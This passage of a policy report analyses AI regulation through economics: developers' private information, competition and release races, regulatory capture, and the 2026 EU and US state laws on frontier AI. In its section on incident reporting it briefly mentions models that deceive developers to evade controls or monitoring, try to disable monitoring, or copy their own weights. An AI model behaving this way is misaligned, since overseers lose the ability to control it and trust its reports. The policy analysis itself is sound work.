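The choice of test users also matters. The theory treats everyone in the population as identical, but a company is likely to give a dangerous model first to organisations it trusts. They may discover accidents and technical faults, but they can't show how criminals would use the model. For some kinds of misuse, a reliable answer may require testing with close to the whole population, so the regulator would be unlikely to learn anything from a small test.

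Slow harms are even harder to measure. Political polarisation or the loss of human skills may take years to develop, so early measurements would usually be too low. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that the harm in the test period equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero.

Suppose a harmful product has only a 50% chance of showing its harm during the test. If the test finds no harm, there is still a 25% chance that the product is harmful. The expected harm is about $3,800 per user, compared with a benefit of $100, so the regulator should still refuse approval. A clean result would justify a full release only if the test caught about 99% of harmful products. A longer test would catch more of them, but a test that takes years would outlast the product. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

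## What happens when developers compete or leave, or the regulator cannot bind itself?

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator deals with a single firm and keeps every promise. Frontier AI has several leading developers, some of which could move abroad, and governments rewrite their AI rules from one year to the next. These differences change what a regulator can learn, sometimes in its favour.

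### Is a frontier developer a monopolist?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs almost nothing. If two firms each train a similar model, they spend $2 billion to serve customers whom one firm could have served for $1 billion. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI fits this description. They add that a company with more users collects more training data, which improves its model and attracts still more users. Narechania wants governments to consider regulating AI companies' prices and products before a monopolist is strong enough to resist.

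Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the economics of AI do not favor a single developer. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but they point out that training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Data from users also matters less than it did, because models now improve largely by attempting tasks in virtual environments that engineers build. They count only about three companies at the frontier, but think a little market power may help, since it rewards innovation as a patent does.

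They have the stronger argument about prices. For safety, though, the frontier matters more than the wider market, because a new danger will usually appear first in models that only three or four companies have. For about six months, those companies are nearly the only source of information about it. Because other developers can imitate the leaders cheaply, limiting only the leaders also delays a dangerous ability by only about six months.

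Most of the earlier results require the developer to have private information but not to be a monopoly. A developer with rivals can still earn an information rent, and fees still can't separate safe developers from risky ones if both gain equally from a wider release. The rules for audits and evidence don't require a monopoly either. The Baron–Myerson price does require one, because the regulator sets the price and output of the whole market. Fees are an intermediate case, because the regulator has to know roughly what a licence is worth, and with competition that depends on what rivals do.

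Losing a developer also does less harm when it has rivals. In the earlier example, a price cap of $2 left customers with no supplier half the time. With two firms whose costs are unrelated, that happens only a quarter of the time.

### Comparing one developer with another

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed that a regulator set each firm's price according to the costs of similar firms. A firm's own savings then don't lower its price, so it has a strong incentive to cut costs. The regulator doesn't need to know how low costs could go.

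A regulator could compare safety records in the same way. Suppose two developers run AI agents on a similar scale. Good safeguards cost $6 million a year. With them, a developer has 10 incidents in an ordinary year and 20 in a year when attackers discover a new technique. Without them, it has 20 and 30. A regulator that sees 20 incidents at a single developer can't tell whether the developer was careless or the year was bad. But if it sees 20 at one developer and 10 at the other, it knows the first was careless.

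The regulator could make the developer with more incidents pay its rival $1 million for each extra incident. Safeguards then improve a developer's position by $10 million whatever the rival does, so both developers buy them and neither pays the other. A fine for having more incidents than the rival would be less reliable, because if both developers were careless, neither would pay the fine or have a reason to start buying safeguards.

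The developers could save a total of $12 million by agreeing to be careless. Each would gain $4 million by breaking the agreement, but the agreement might still last among a few companies that expect to compete with each other for years.

The scheme also needs someone other than the developers to count the incidents, since paying for each one would discourage developers from looking for them. The two developers must be similar, or differ only in ways the regulator can observe and adjust for, such as the number of agent runs.

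Comparing developers' results cannot reveal a danger that all of them miss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the latest models all have some dangerous ability, and each developer's tests miss it 20% of the time but never raise a false alarm. Clean results from two developers lower the chance to about 1% if their tests fail independently. If the tests always fail together, for example because the models recognise the same benchmark, the chance is still about 5%, the same as after one clean result.

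### Why more firms can tell the regulator less

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that a regulator can learn less by asking more companies. In its model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that several firms want to use. One of them, the incumbent, also sells the existing product. The firms know how good each new product would be, while the regulator knows only the probabilities and is especially averse to poor products, which do harm. The best product takes the whole market.

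An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even with a product worse than the existing one. The incumbent risks losing its existing sales, so it recommends approval only if it would win with a better product than it sells now. This makes its recommendation believable, but it is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

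For example, suppose the existing product has a quality of 1, and the quality of each new product follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Suppose also that the regulator fears harm so much that it approves a new product only when the incumbent recommends it.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
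| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% |

With ten firms, the new technology is almost certainly an improvement, and the regulator almost always blocks it.

Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical example. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster, RCA, told the US regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The regulator imposed restrictions that delayed FM for well over a decade, and RCA profited when FM arrived. In their model, this outcome doesn't require corruption, because the regulator has good reason to listen to the incumbent and ignore everyone else.

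A comparable case in AI might be a leading developer advising a government not to let rivals publish their models' weights. The advice may be correct, but the developer would have a reason to give it even if publication threatened only its own sales.

Callander and Li suggest three ways to reduce the problem, none of which removes it:

- The regulator can delay competition in the new technology, so that the incumbent has less to fear from recommending it.
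- It can encourage competition in the existing market, which makes the incumbent's information less important.
- It can allow takeovers, which change who the incumbent is and therefore what it wants to reveal.

The result applies when firms can make claims but can't prove them. Callander and Li also exclude technologies that a regulator can try out on a small scale and harms that liability already deters. They assume that a firm with nothing to gain stays silent, although in other equilibria all the firms tell the truth. The result is therefore another reason to ask developers for evidence instead of advice.

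### Racing to release

Competition also changes what developers do. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two developers whose products become better and safer with more development time. In the model, the developer that releases first gets more than half of the market.

An example using Qi's formulas shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model reaches 63% of its possible quality after one year and 86% after two, and profits lose about 10% of their value for each year of delay. A developer without rivals releases its model after 2.4 years, at 91% of its possible quality. If there are two developers and the first to release gets 60% of the market, both release after less than nine months, at 51%. Both would prefer to wait, but neither can trust the other to do so.

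Qi finds that additional developers make the race worse, which puts safety in conflict with competition policy. The paper's main real-world example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

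In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard ends the race because nobody can win by releasing a worse product. But the regulator must be able to measure quality, and a regulator that could measure safety that well would already have solved much of its information problem.

Qi also claims that a compulsory wait between announcement and release would make models worse, because developers would rush to announce and they stop improving a model once they announce it. This doesn't seem to follow from the paper's formula. The wait delays both developers' revenue equally, so it gives neither a reason to announce earlier. It would still waste time unless reviewers found faults that the developer then fixed, a possibility the paper's formal model leaves out.

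Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study what rivalry does to research into harms. Each firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. In their example, the share spent on investigation is also the chance of finding out how harmful the product is, and everyone sees the result. A monopolist spends 47.5%. With two rivals, spending depends on how far luck decides which of them wins the market:

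| Role of luck (standard deviation) | Share each rival spends | Chance that at least one learns the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 52% |

Each rival always spends less on looking for harms than a monopolist would. If a small lead in development decides the market, both rivals stop looking. If luck matters a lot, the two together may learn more than a monopolist would, but only when both products share the same harm. That result could apply to a danger that all capable models share, but not to a fault in one developer's model.

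### Regulating only the last firm in the chain

Business partners' safety decisions affect one another, as rivals' do. The developer of a general-purpose model often supplies it to a specialist, such as a company that adapts it for hospitals, and the two share the revenue. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a safety standard applies to one or both of these companies.

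In the simplest model, the general developer invests in safety and the specialist then adds to it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers value safety, so total revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5, and earns about 0.19.

If the regulator now requires a safety level of 0.4, but only from the specialist, the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The general developer can add no safety of its own and rely on the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist does so because it still earns 0.04, which is better than leaving the market. The general developer's profit rises to 0.20.

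With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the general developer would lose too much revenue if it added nothing. At 0.5 or above, the standard guarantees at least the old level of safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this model, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, there is always some weak standard that lowers safety when applied to the specialist alone. The drop can be small. In their own example, which lets the companies renegotiate the split, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

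Standards for both companies can do much better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each adds 0.5. The product is twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. Without the standards, each company would add less, even if both had agreed to these levels, because it pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue from it.

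More generally, both companies gain if the regulator requires each to add the same small amount of safety beyond what it would have chosen. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 versions in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and again found both effects.

The companies gain from a standard that applies to both of them only because customers pay for safety. When the harm falls on people other than customers, the standard can still make the product safer, but the companies have less reason to welcome it.

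### What if the developer can leave?

To keep a developer from leaving, a regulator has to make it at least as well off as it would be elsewhere. In the earlier monitoring menu, the developer with the highest costs paid a licence fee of $150 million and kept no profit. If every developer could earn $50 million by leaving, the regulator would have to cut every fee by $50 million, but it could keep the monitoring requirements the same.

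But the fee for the strictest option was only $75 million. If leaving is worth more than that, the regulator would have to start paying the developers with the lowest monitoring costs. If it can't pay, it would have to ask them for less monitoring.

How much a developer gains by leaving depends on what the rule covers. If the rule applies to every model sold in a country, a developer that moves its head office must still comply unless it gives up its customers there. If the rule applies to training, the developer can train elsewhere and continue to sell. But a rule that covers only sales can miss harms during training, such as the Medicare breach. To influence training abroad, Australia would have to make access to its market depend on how developers train their models.

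Countries may also compete to attract developers. Suppose hosting a developer is worth 10 to either of two countries, and lax rules in the host country harm both countries by 4 each. If both have strict rules, each has an even chance of hosting the developer and expects to gain 5. If one country relaxes its rules, it attracts the developer and gains 6 (10 − 4), while the other loses 4. The other country then relaxes its rules too, and each expects to gain only 1 (5 − 4).

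With a larger harm, such as 8, neither country would relax its rules first, because it would get 2 instead of 5. But if one has already relaxed its rules, the other can't avoid the harm by staying strict and might as well compete for the developer. Both countries could therefore settle on strict rules or on lax ones, and they mainly need to assure each other that they will stay strict. Assurances won't be enough if one government thinks the harm is close to zero.

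Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, treats both countries and companies as strategic players in this competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how appeals to American technological leadership have accompanied threats to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressure on allies to deregulate. Countries could limit this competition by harmonising their rules. ProMarket notes that companies may support this because complying with many different rules is expensive.

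It is unclear how much regulation helps foreign rivals. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that US companies divert engineers and money to complying with foreign rules, while Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, observes that Beijing regulated AI and that Chinese AI companies then took off. This is evidence against the view that regulation must hold an industry back, though it doesn't show that regulation helped those companies.

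Customers can switch to a foreign product even if the developer stays. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and advertised that access was not limited by borders. Z.ai had presumably finished the model before the order, but the order made it easier to sell. A strict rule for one developer protects the public less if users move to a model that no regulator can recall.

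### Why a developer might hide that safety is cheap

If a developer shows it can be safe cheaply, the regulator may impose stricter rules on it next year. This is the ratchet effect, which British energy companies also fear. It arises because the regulator can't bind itself or its successor to ignore what it has learned.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year before it pays for monitoring, and only the developer knows whether its monitoring is cheap or expensive:

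| Developer's type | Cost of basic monitoring | Cost of full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $10 million | $20 million |
| Expensive | $40 million | $90 million |

For a single year, the regulator can let the developer choose between basic monitoring with a $60 million fee and full monitoring with a $50 million fee. The expensive type chooses basic monitoring and breaks even. The cheap type earns $30 million either way, so slightly lowering the fee for full monitoring makes it choose that option.

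Now suppose the rules last two years but the regulator can change the fees after the first. Once a developer has chosen full monitoring, the regulator knows that the developer's costs are low and raises its fee to $80 million, which leaves the developer no profit in the second year. A low-cost developer will therefore pretend to have high costs, because pretending earns it $30 million in each year, while honesty earns it $30 million in total.

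To prevent this, the regulator has to provide all $60 million in the first year, by cutting the fee for full monitoring to $20 million. Over three years, pretending is worth $90 million, so the regulator would have to pay the developer $10 million to choose full monitoring in the first year. But then the expensive type would choose full monitoring too, earn $20 million, and leave before the fee went up, so the menu would no longer separate the types.

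A regulator that could keep its promises would give up the same $60 million over two years or $90 million over three. It would spread the profit over the years, so the expensive type could not take the money and leave.

This may be part of the reason why OpenAI doesn't disclose what its monitoring costs, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain that equally well.

The usual remedy is to fix the rules for several years, as Ofgem does with its price controls, but a five-year rule for AI could be out of date within months. A regulator could instead promise not to raise a developer's fees because of what it learns about costs, while keeping the right to act on any danger it learns about. The promise would be more credible in a law or a contract than in a policy statement.

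Comparing developers also helps here. If the regulator sets each developer's terms according to a rival's costs, a developer that reveals its monitoring costs are low makes its rival's terms stricter rather than its own, which it may not mind.

A regulator may also fail to carry out its threats. Shleifer's scheme works only if the regulator is willing to let an inefficient firm go bankrupt. Similarly, once millions of people depend on an AI model, a threat to withdraw it if it is unsafe becomes less believable, which gives the developer a reason to expand quickly.

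### Captured regulators and over-cautious ones

This report has so far assumed that the regulator wants what is best for the public. A captured regulator serves the industry instead, perhaps because its staff hope to work there later. Information rents make capture more likely. In the last example, the low-cost developer would pay up to $30 million a year to stop an official from revealing its costs.

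Laffont and Tirole argued in 1991 that the threat of capture is a reason to use rules that leave firms less rent to protect, even if those rules give firms weaker incentives to cut costs. For AI, this might mean setting one requirement for all developers instead of offering a menu. Giving outsiders access to the evidence would also help, because officials could not then hide it.

Figueroa and colleagues consider a regulator with the opposite bias. It cares about consumers and the harm to society but ignores the firm's profit, so it is too cautious. It can act only once the product is on the market, when it may investigate the harm, ban the product or, with proof of harm, fine the firm.

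Suppose a product is worth 1 to consumers and earns 1 in profit, and the regulator has proved that it causes 1.5 in harm. Society still gains 0.5, but the regulator ignores profit, so it counts a loss of 0.5 and bans the product. If it can collect a fine of at least 0.5 for consumers, it allows the product. If it hasn't proved the harm but expects it to be 1.5, it can't impose a fine and bans the product anyway. In this example, the law should forbid bans without proof.

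Figueroa and colleagues derive limits on the regulator's powers that would correct its bias. With these numbers, they are:

| Expected harm | Fines | Bans without proof | Budget for investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any level | Make no difference | Limited |
| Between 1 and 2 | At least the harm minus 1 | Forbidden | Limited |
| Above 2 | All of the profit | Allowed | Enough for a thorough investigation |

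Without the budget limit, the regulator would investigate too much, because it gains from the fines it can impose and ignores the profit that a ban destroys.

A serious side effect of these limits is that the firm stops investigating harms itself. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the firm's research can only expose it to fines or a ban. If the regulator bans them, the firm needs research to stay in the market, but the fines then take all of its profit. To encourage research, the regulator has to ban more readily and set lower fines than would otherwise be best. In the numerical examples, where the product is worth 2 in total, encouraging research is worthwhile only when the expected harm is about 1.65 or more.

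A small chance of an AI catastrophe can put a product in the last row of the table. A one in 1,000 chance of a harm of 3,000 is an expected harm of 3, so the regulator should be able to ban the product without proof. But the regulator can ban it only after release, which may be too late if the harm happens quickly or the developer has published the model's weights.

The remedies for the two biases conflict. A smaller budget restrains an over-cautious regulator, but it makes a captured one even more dependent on what developers choose to tell it. A legislature therefore has to judge which bias its regulator is likely to have before deciding how much money and power to give it.

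## What choices do the rules of 2026 offer developers?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In delegation terms, the permitted set includes almost everything. The laws require developers to write down how they manage danger, follow what they wrote and report certain accidents. Developers still choose which promises to make, and sometimes which set of rules to follow or who audits them. A regulator might learn something from each of these choices.

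### Following Europe's code or proving compliance another way

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. Article 55 requires the developers to test these models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A developer can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Otherwise, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

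OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and that other developers can expect more requests for information.

Suppose following the Code costs $5 million a year for a developer with established safety procedures and $15 million for one without, while the other route costs either of them $10 million. The prepared developer signs and the unprepared one doesn't, so the Commission knows whom to look at first. If extra requests for information raise the cost of the other route to $20 million, both sign and the Commission learns nothing from the choice. The Commission doesn't learn how dangerous a model is in either case, because a company with good procedures can still have a dangerous model. Meta's refusal to sign is also hard to interpret,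 since the company blamed legal uncertainty.

The Commission learns more from what developers must do after signing. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. This resembles a safety case, except that the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and doesn't wait for the office's verdict. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its questions. It can test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

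### Safety promises that developers write themselves

*California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Mayer Brown, 2025) summarises the four main duties in California's SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template and take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois doesn't require the frameworks until 2028. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

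The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe in its framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable danger, so a developer could define danger so narrowly that hardly any model qualified, and the law would hold it only to that definition. The developer can also relax its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

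Developers that make strict promises risk a fine for breaking them and get no legal reward for keeping them, but customers may reward these developers. Suppose a developer would win $20 million of extra business by promising to monitor all use of its model, and that monitoring costs $10 million for one type of developer and $40 million for another. If developers always kept their promises, only the first type would make this promise, and the regulator would learn which developers can monitor cheaply.

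The second type could also make the promise and break it. Suppose outsiders expose a broken promise 80% of the time, and the developer then loses the extra business and pays a fine of $1 million. The false promise still earns $3.2 million on average. A fine of more than $5 million would make it unprofitable, but the maximum in California is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum in New York and Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The incentive constraint therefore fails in this example under all three laws, unless the loss of trust from a false promise would cost the developer much more than the fine.

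### Who checks the promises?

An 80% chance of exposure is probably an overestimate for California and New York, because neither state requires an independent audit. Both states ask developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor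 the next year. The developer may also redact the report before sending a copy to the state.

The audit can reveal some of the developer's hidden effort, such as whether it ran the tests it promised. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether those tests were any good, so a developer that follows a lax framework can get a clean report. The audit may even encourage lax frameworks, because a developer that expects to miss an ambitious target can avoid a bad report by promising less.

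Illinois also has a requirement that resembles a licence. From 2027, large developers may not operate in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the Act's administrative costs. The statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not its models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Developers can comply with federal rules instead of Illinois's own, provided the state has designated the federal rules as equivalent and they also require independent audits. New York has a similar option for incident reports. Since the federal rules have to be about as demanding as the state's, a regulator could learn little about a developer's safety from its choice between them.

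California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider that the developer had an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) refers to whether the developer had an audit, not to the result. A developer with poor practices might therefore get some of the same benefit in court as one with good practices, which would make hiring an auditor weaker evidence of good practices.

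AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and lets the state remove those who break the bill's independence rules. Those rules became weaker before the bill passed. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

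### The White House accord and the unpublished review

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Signing carries little risk, so developers with poor safeguards have no more reason to refuse than those with good ones.

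A separate federal scheme might restrict developers more, but its terms were secret for at least its first three months. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies were still asking the President to publish the framework. In August ARI had claimed in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers in practice needed permission that no statute required. Secret criteria are harder to game, but a developer that doesn't know them can't tell which safeguards or tests would be enough.

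The table compares the public rules. Its last column gives a judgement on whether the incentive constraint holds.

| Rule | What the developer may choose | What the choice could reveal | Who checks | Highest fine for a false report | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Code or another way to comply | Its cost of complying | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably, if the Commission checks often enough |
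| California SB 53 | The content of its framework | How much safety it will promise | No required auditor | $1 million | Only if lost trust costs far more than the fine |
| New York RAISE Act | The content of its framework | How much safety it will promise | No required auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if lost trust costs far more than the fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | The content of its framework, and its auditor | How much safety it will promise | A yearly auditor from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | More often than in the other states, if auditors are strict |
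| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whether to have an audit | Its confidence in its own practices | The state checks auditors, not models | None for developers | Unclear, because the benefit depends on the court |
| White House accord | Whether to sign | Very little | An external auditor | None | Only if lost trust costs enough |

### Which incidents must a developer report?

All three state laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

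- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

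Outsiders would often hear about the first three anyway, because they involve deaths, injuries or enormous losses. The fourth is the most likely to be known only to the developer, which also makes the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable event. No public account of it mentions an injury or a stolen model, and OpenAI has not said that the model deceived the company to get around its controls. After a similar breach of an Illinois government portal in 2027, a developer could apparently stay silent for 29 days without breaking the reporting rule. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, but its list of reportable events seems to leave out this kind of breach.

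The deadlines for reporting a qualifying event are short. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White contrast New York's 72-hour limit with California's 15 days. Illinois also allows 72 hours. New York and Illinois let developers file a short first report and amend it later, so a developer can't justify a delay like OpenAI's by saying it needs more facts.

The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves a different gap. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the definition covers far smaller accidents than the American laws do. But harm has to have occurred, so a developer does not have to report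 that a model tried and failed to disable its monitoring. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they may also leave out an experimental model that the company never intends to release.

The Code of Practice partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights to another computer. But a developer that expects many such breaches has a reason not to sign, because non-signatories can argue that only the narrower legal definition applies to them. The Commission could counter this by asking non-signatories specifically about breaches, since it can fine them for misleading answers.

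### Would a developer gain by reporting?

A developer that reports an incident can lose customers and face lawsuits even if it isn't fined. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million if an incident became public, and would also pay a $1 million fine if it had hidden the incident. If every report became public, the developer would report only incidents it thought had at least a 98% chance of coming out anyway.

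New York and Illinois make reporting less costly by keeping the reports confidential. Both exempt them from freedom of information requests and will publish only anonymised totals. If a confidential report costs the developer $10 million, mostly because it might leak or lead to an investigation, the developer reports when the chance of discovery is above about 20%. Without any fine, the threshold would be exactly 20%, so nearly all of the effect comes from confidentiality. A fine of 3% of turnover would have a much larger effect than the current fine. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, it would be $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 1.5%.

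In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied penalties for offenders who report themselves. Suppose an offence carries a fine of $100 million and the regulator discovers it 20% of the time. An offender that stays silent expects to pay $20 million on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than that to anyone who comes forward, offenders will report themselves. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much on average, so the deterrent is nearly as strong, and the regulator can save its investigators for companies that haven't reported anything. Companies that dislike risk also prefer the certain payment to a 20% chance of a $100 million fine.

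Illinois has no such discount. An incident report may reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. Suppose the fine is $1 million for breaking the framework and another $1 million for hiding the incident. Considering only the fines, the developer pays $1 million if it reports and risks $2 million if it doesn't, so it stays silent when the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the chance is 20%, the state could get it to report by reducing the fine to just under $400,000 for a framework violation that the developer reports itself.

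In AI, early reports also let the victim repair its systems and other developers check for the same fault. This benefit could justify a larger penalty discount than one that only keeps deterrence constant. Anonymised annual totals come too late for either purpose. State officials may pass individual reports to other government bodies, but other developers have no right to see them.

The argument for a discount depends on the offender knowing about its offence. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that doesn't search its records may never have to report. A discount reduces the penalty if the developer finds something, but it doesn't cover the expense of searching. The frameworks could help, because they must describe how the developer identifies incidents, and an Illinois auditor could check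 whether the developer searched its logs as promised.

### Oversight in return for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would give developers a more meaningful choice than the present laws do. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. If a body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by customers who misused the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for that misuse. Several bodies would compete, for example on cost and technical standards. Ball would have them oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because he thinks individual models change too quickly to be a sound basis for regulation.

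Ball's proposal, like Fryer's menu, lets developers choose between oversight and liability, but it can work even if careful and careless developers make the same choice. Suppose misuse would do harm of 100, which developers can pay for in full, and the chance of misuse is 1% if the developer is careful and 10% if it is careless. Protection from lawsuits is then worth 1 to the careful developer and 10 to the careless one. If meeting the standard costs the careful developer 0.5 and the careless one 4, both choose oversight. The careless developer then has to become careful, which cuts its expected harm from 10 to 1.

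The main objection is that a certified developer no longer pays when customers misuse its models, so it has less reason to go beyond the standard. ARI would not let any examination create immunity or even a presumption against liability. The danger is greatest when the private body is lenient. If it sells certificates for 0.5 without requiring any improvement, the careless developer gains 9.5 and its victims get no compensation. Ball answers that companies need a benefit to volunteer for oversight, and that the protection covers only misuse by customers. He also includes safeguards against private bodies competing by lowering their standards.

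Ball's incentive may be too weak where victims rarely win in court. If they win one case in ten, protection is worth only 0.1 to the careful developer and 1 to the careless one, and neither will pay to meet the genuine standard. Only the careless developer will then want the lenient body's certificate at 0.5. A company won't join a voluntary scheme that costs more than the lawsuits would have, so such a scheme probably works best alongside stricter liability.

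California's SB 813 started closer to Ball's idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. An earlier version set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. A summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that certification could also have protected developers in lawsuits. The final law keeps the verifiers but contains neither the two standards nor the protection, which were most of a developer's reasons to hire a verifier.

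### Private regulators that compete for clients

In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, the government would set the results that licensed private regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. The regulators would compete for developers' business by finding cheaper or better methods. A developer's choice of regulator might reveal which method suits it, though the government wouldn't need this information as long as the results were good.

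Critics expect developers to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients fail to meet the government's standards. That is a good answer for harms common enough to count. Suppose the limit is one serious error per 1,000 uses and a lenient regulator allows three. In a sample of 10,000 uses, the government would find about 30 errors instead of 10, a clear difference.

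The answer is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 per client each year, while a lenient one allows three in 1,000. If each has five clients, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 95% for the strict regulator's clients and 86% for the lenient regulator's. The government will most likely see no disasters under either regulator. To tell them apart, it would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

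### Auditors that the government assigns

ARI's August 2026 framework starts with the government examining companies. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own safety framework, but the government would set minimum standards for its content. Examiners would check whether the company follows its safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, a question the Illinois auditor doesn't have to answer.

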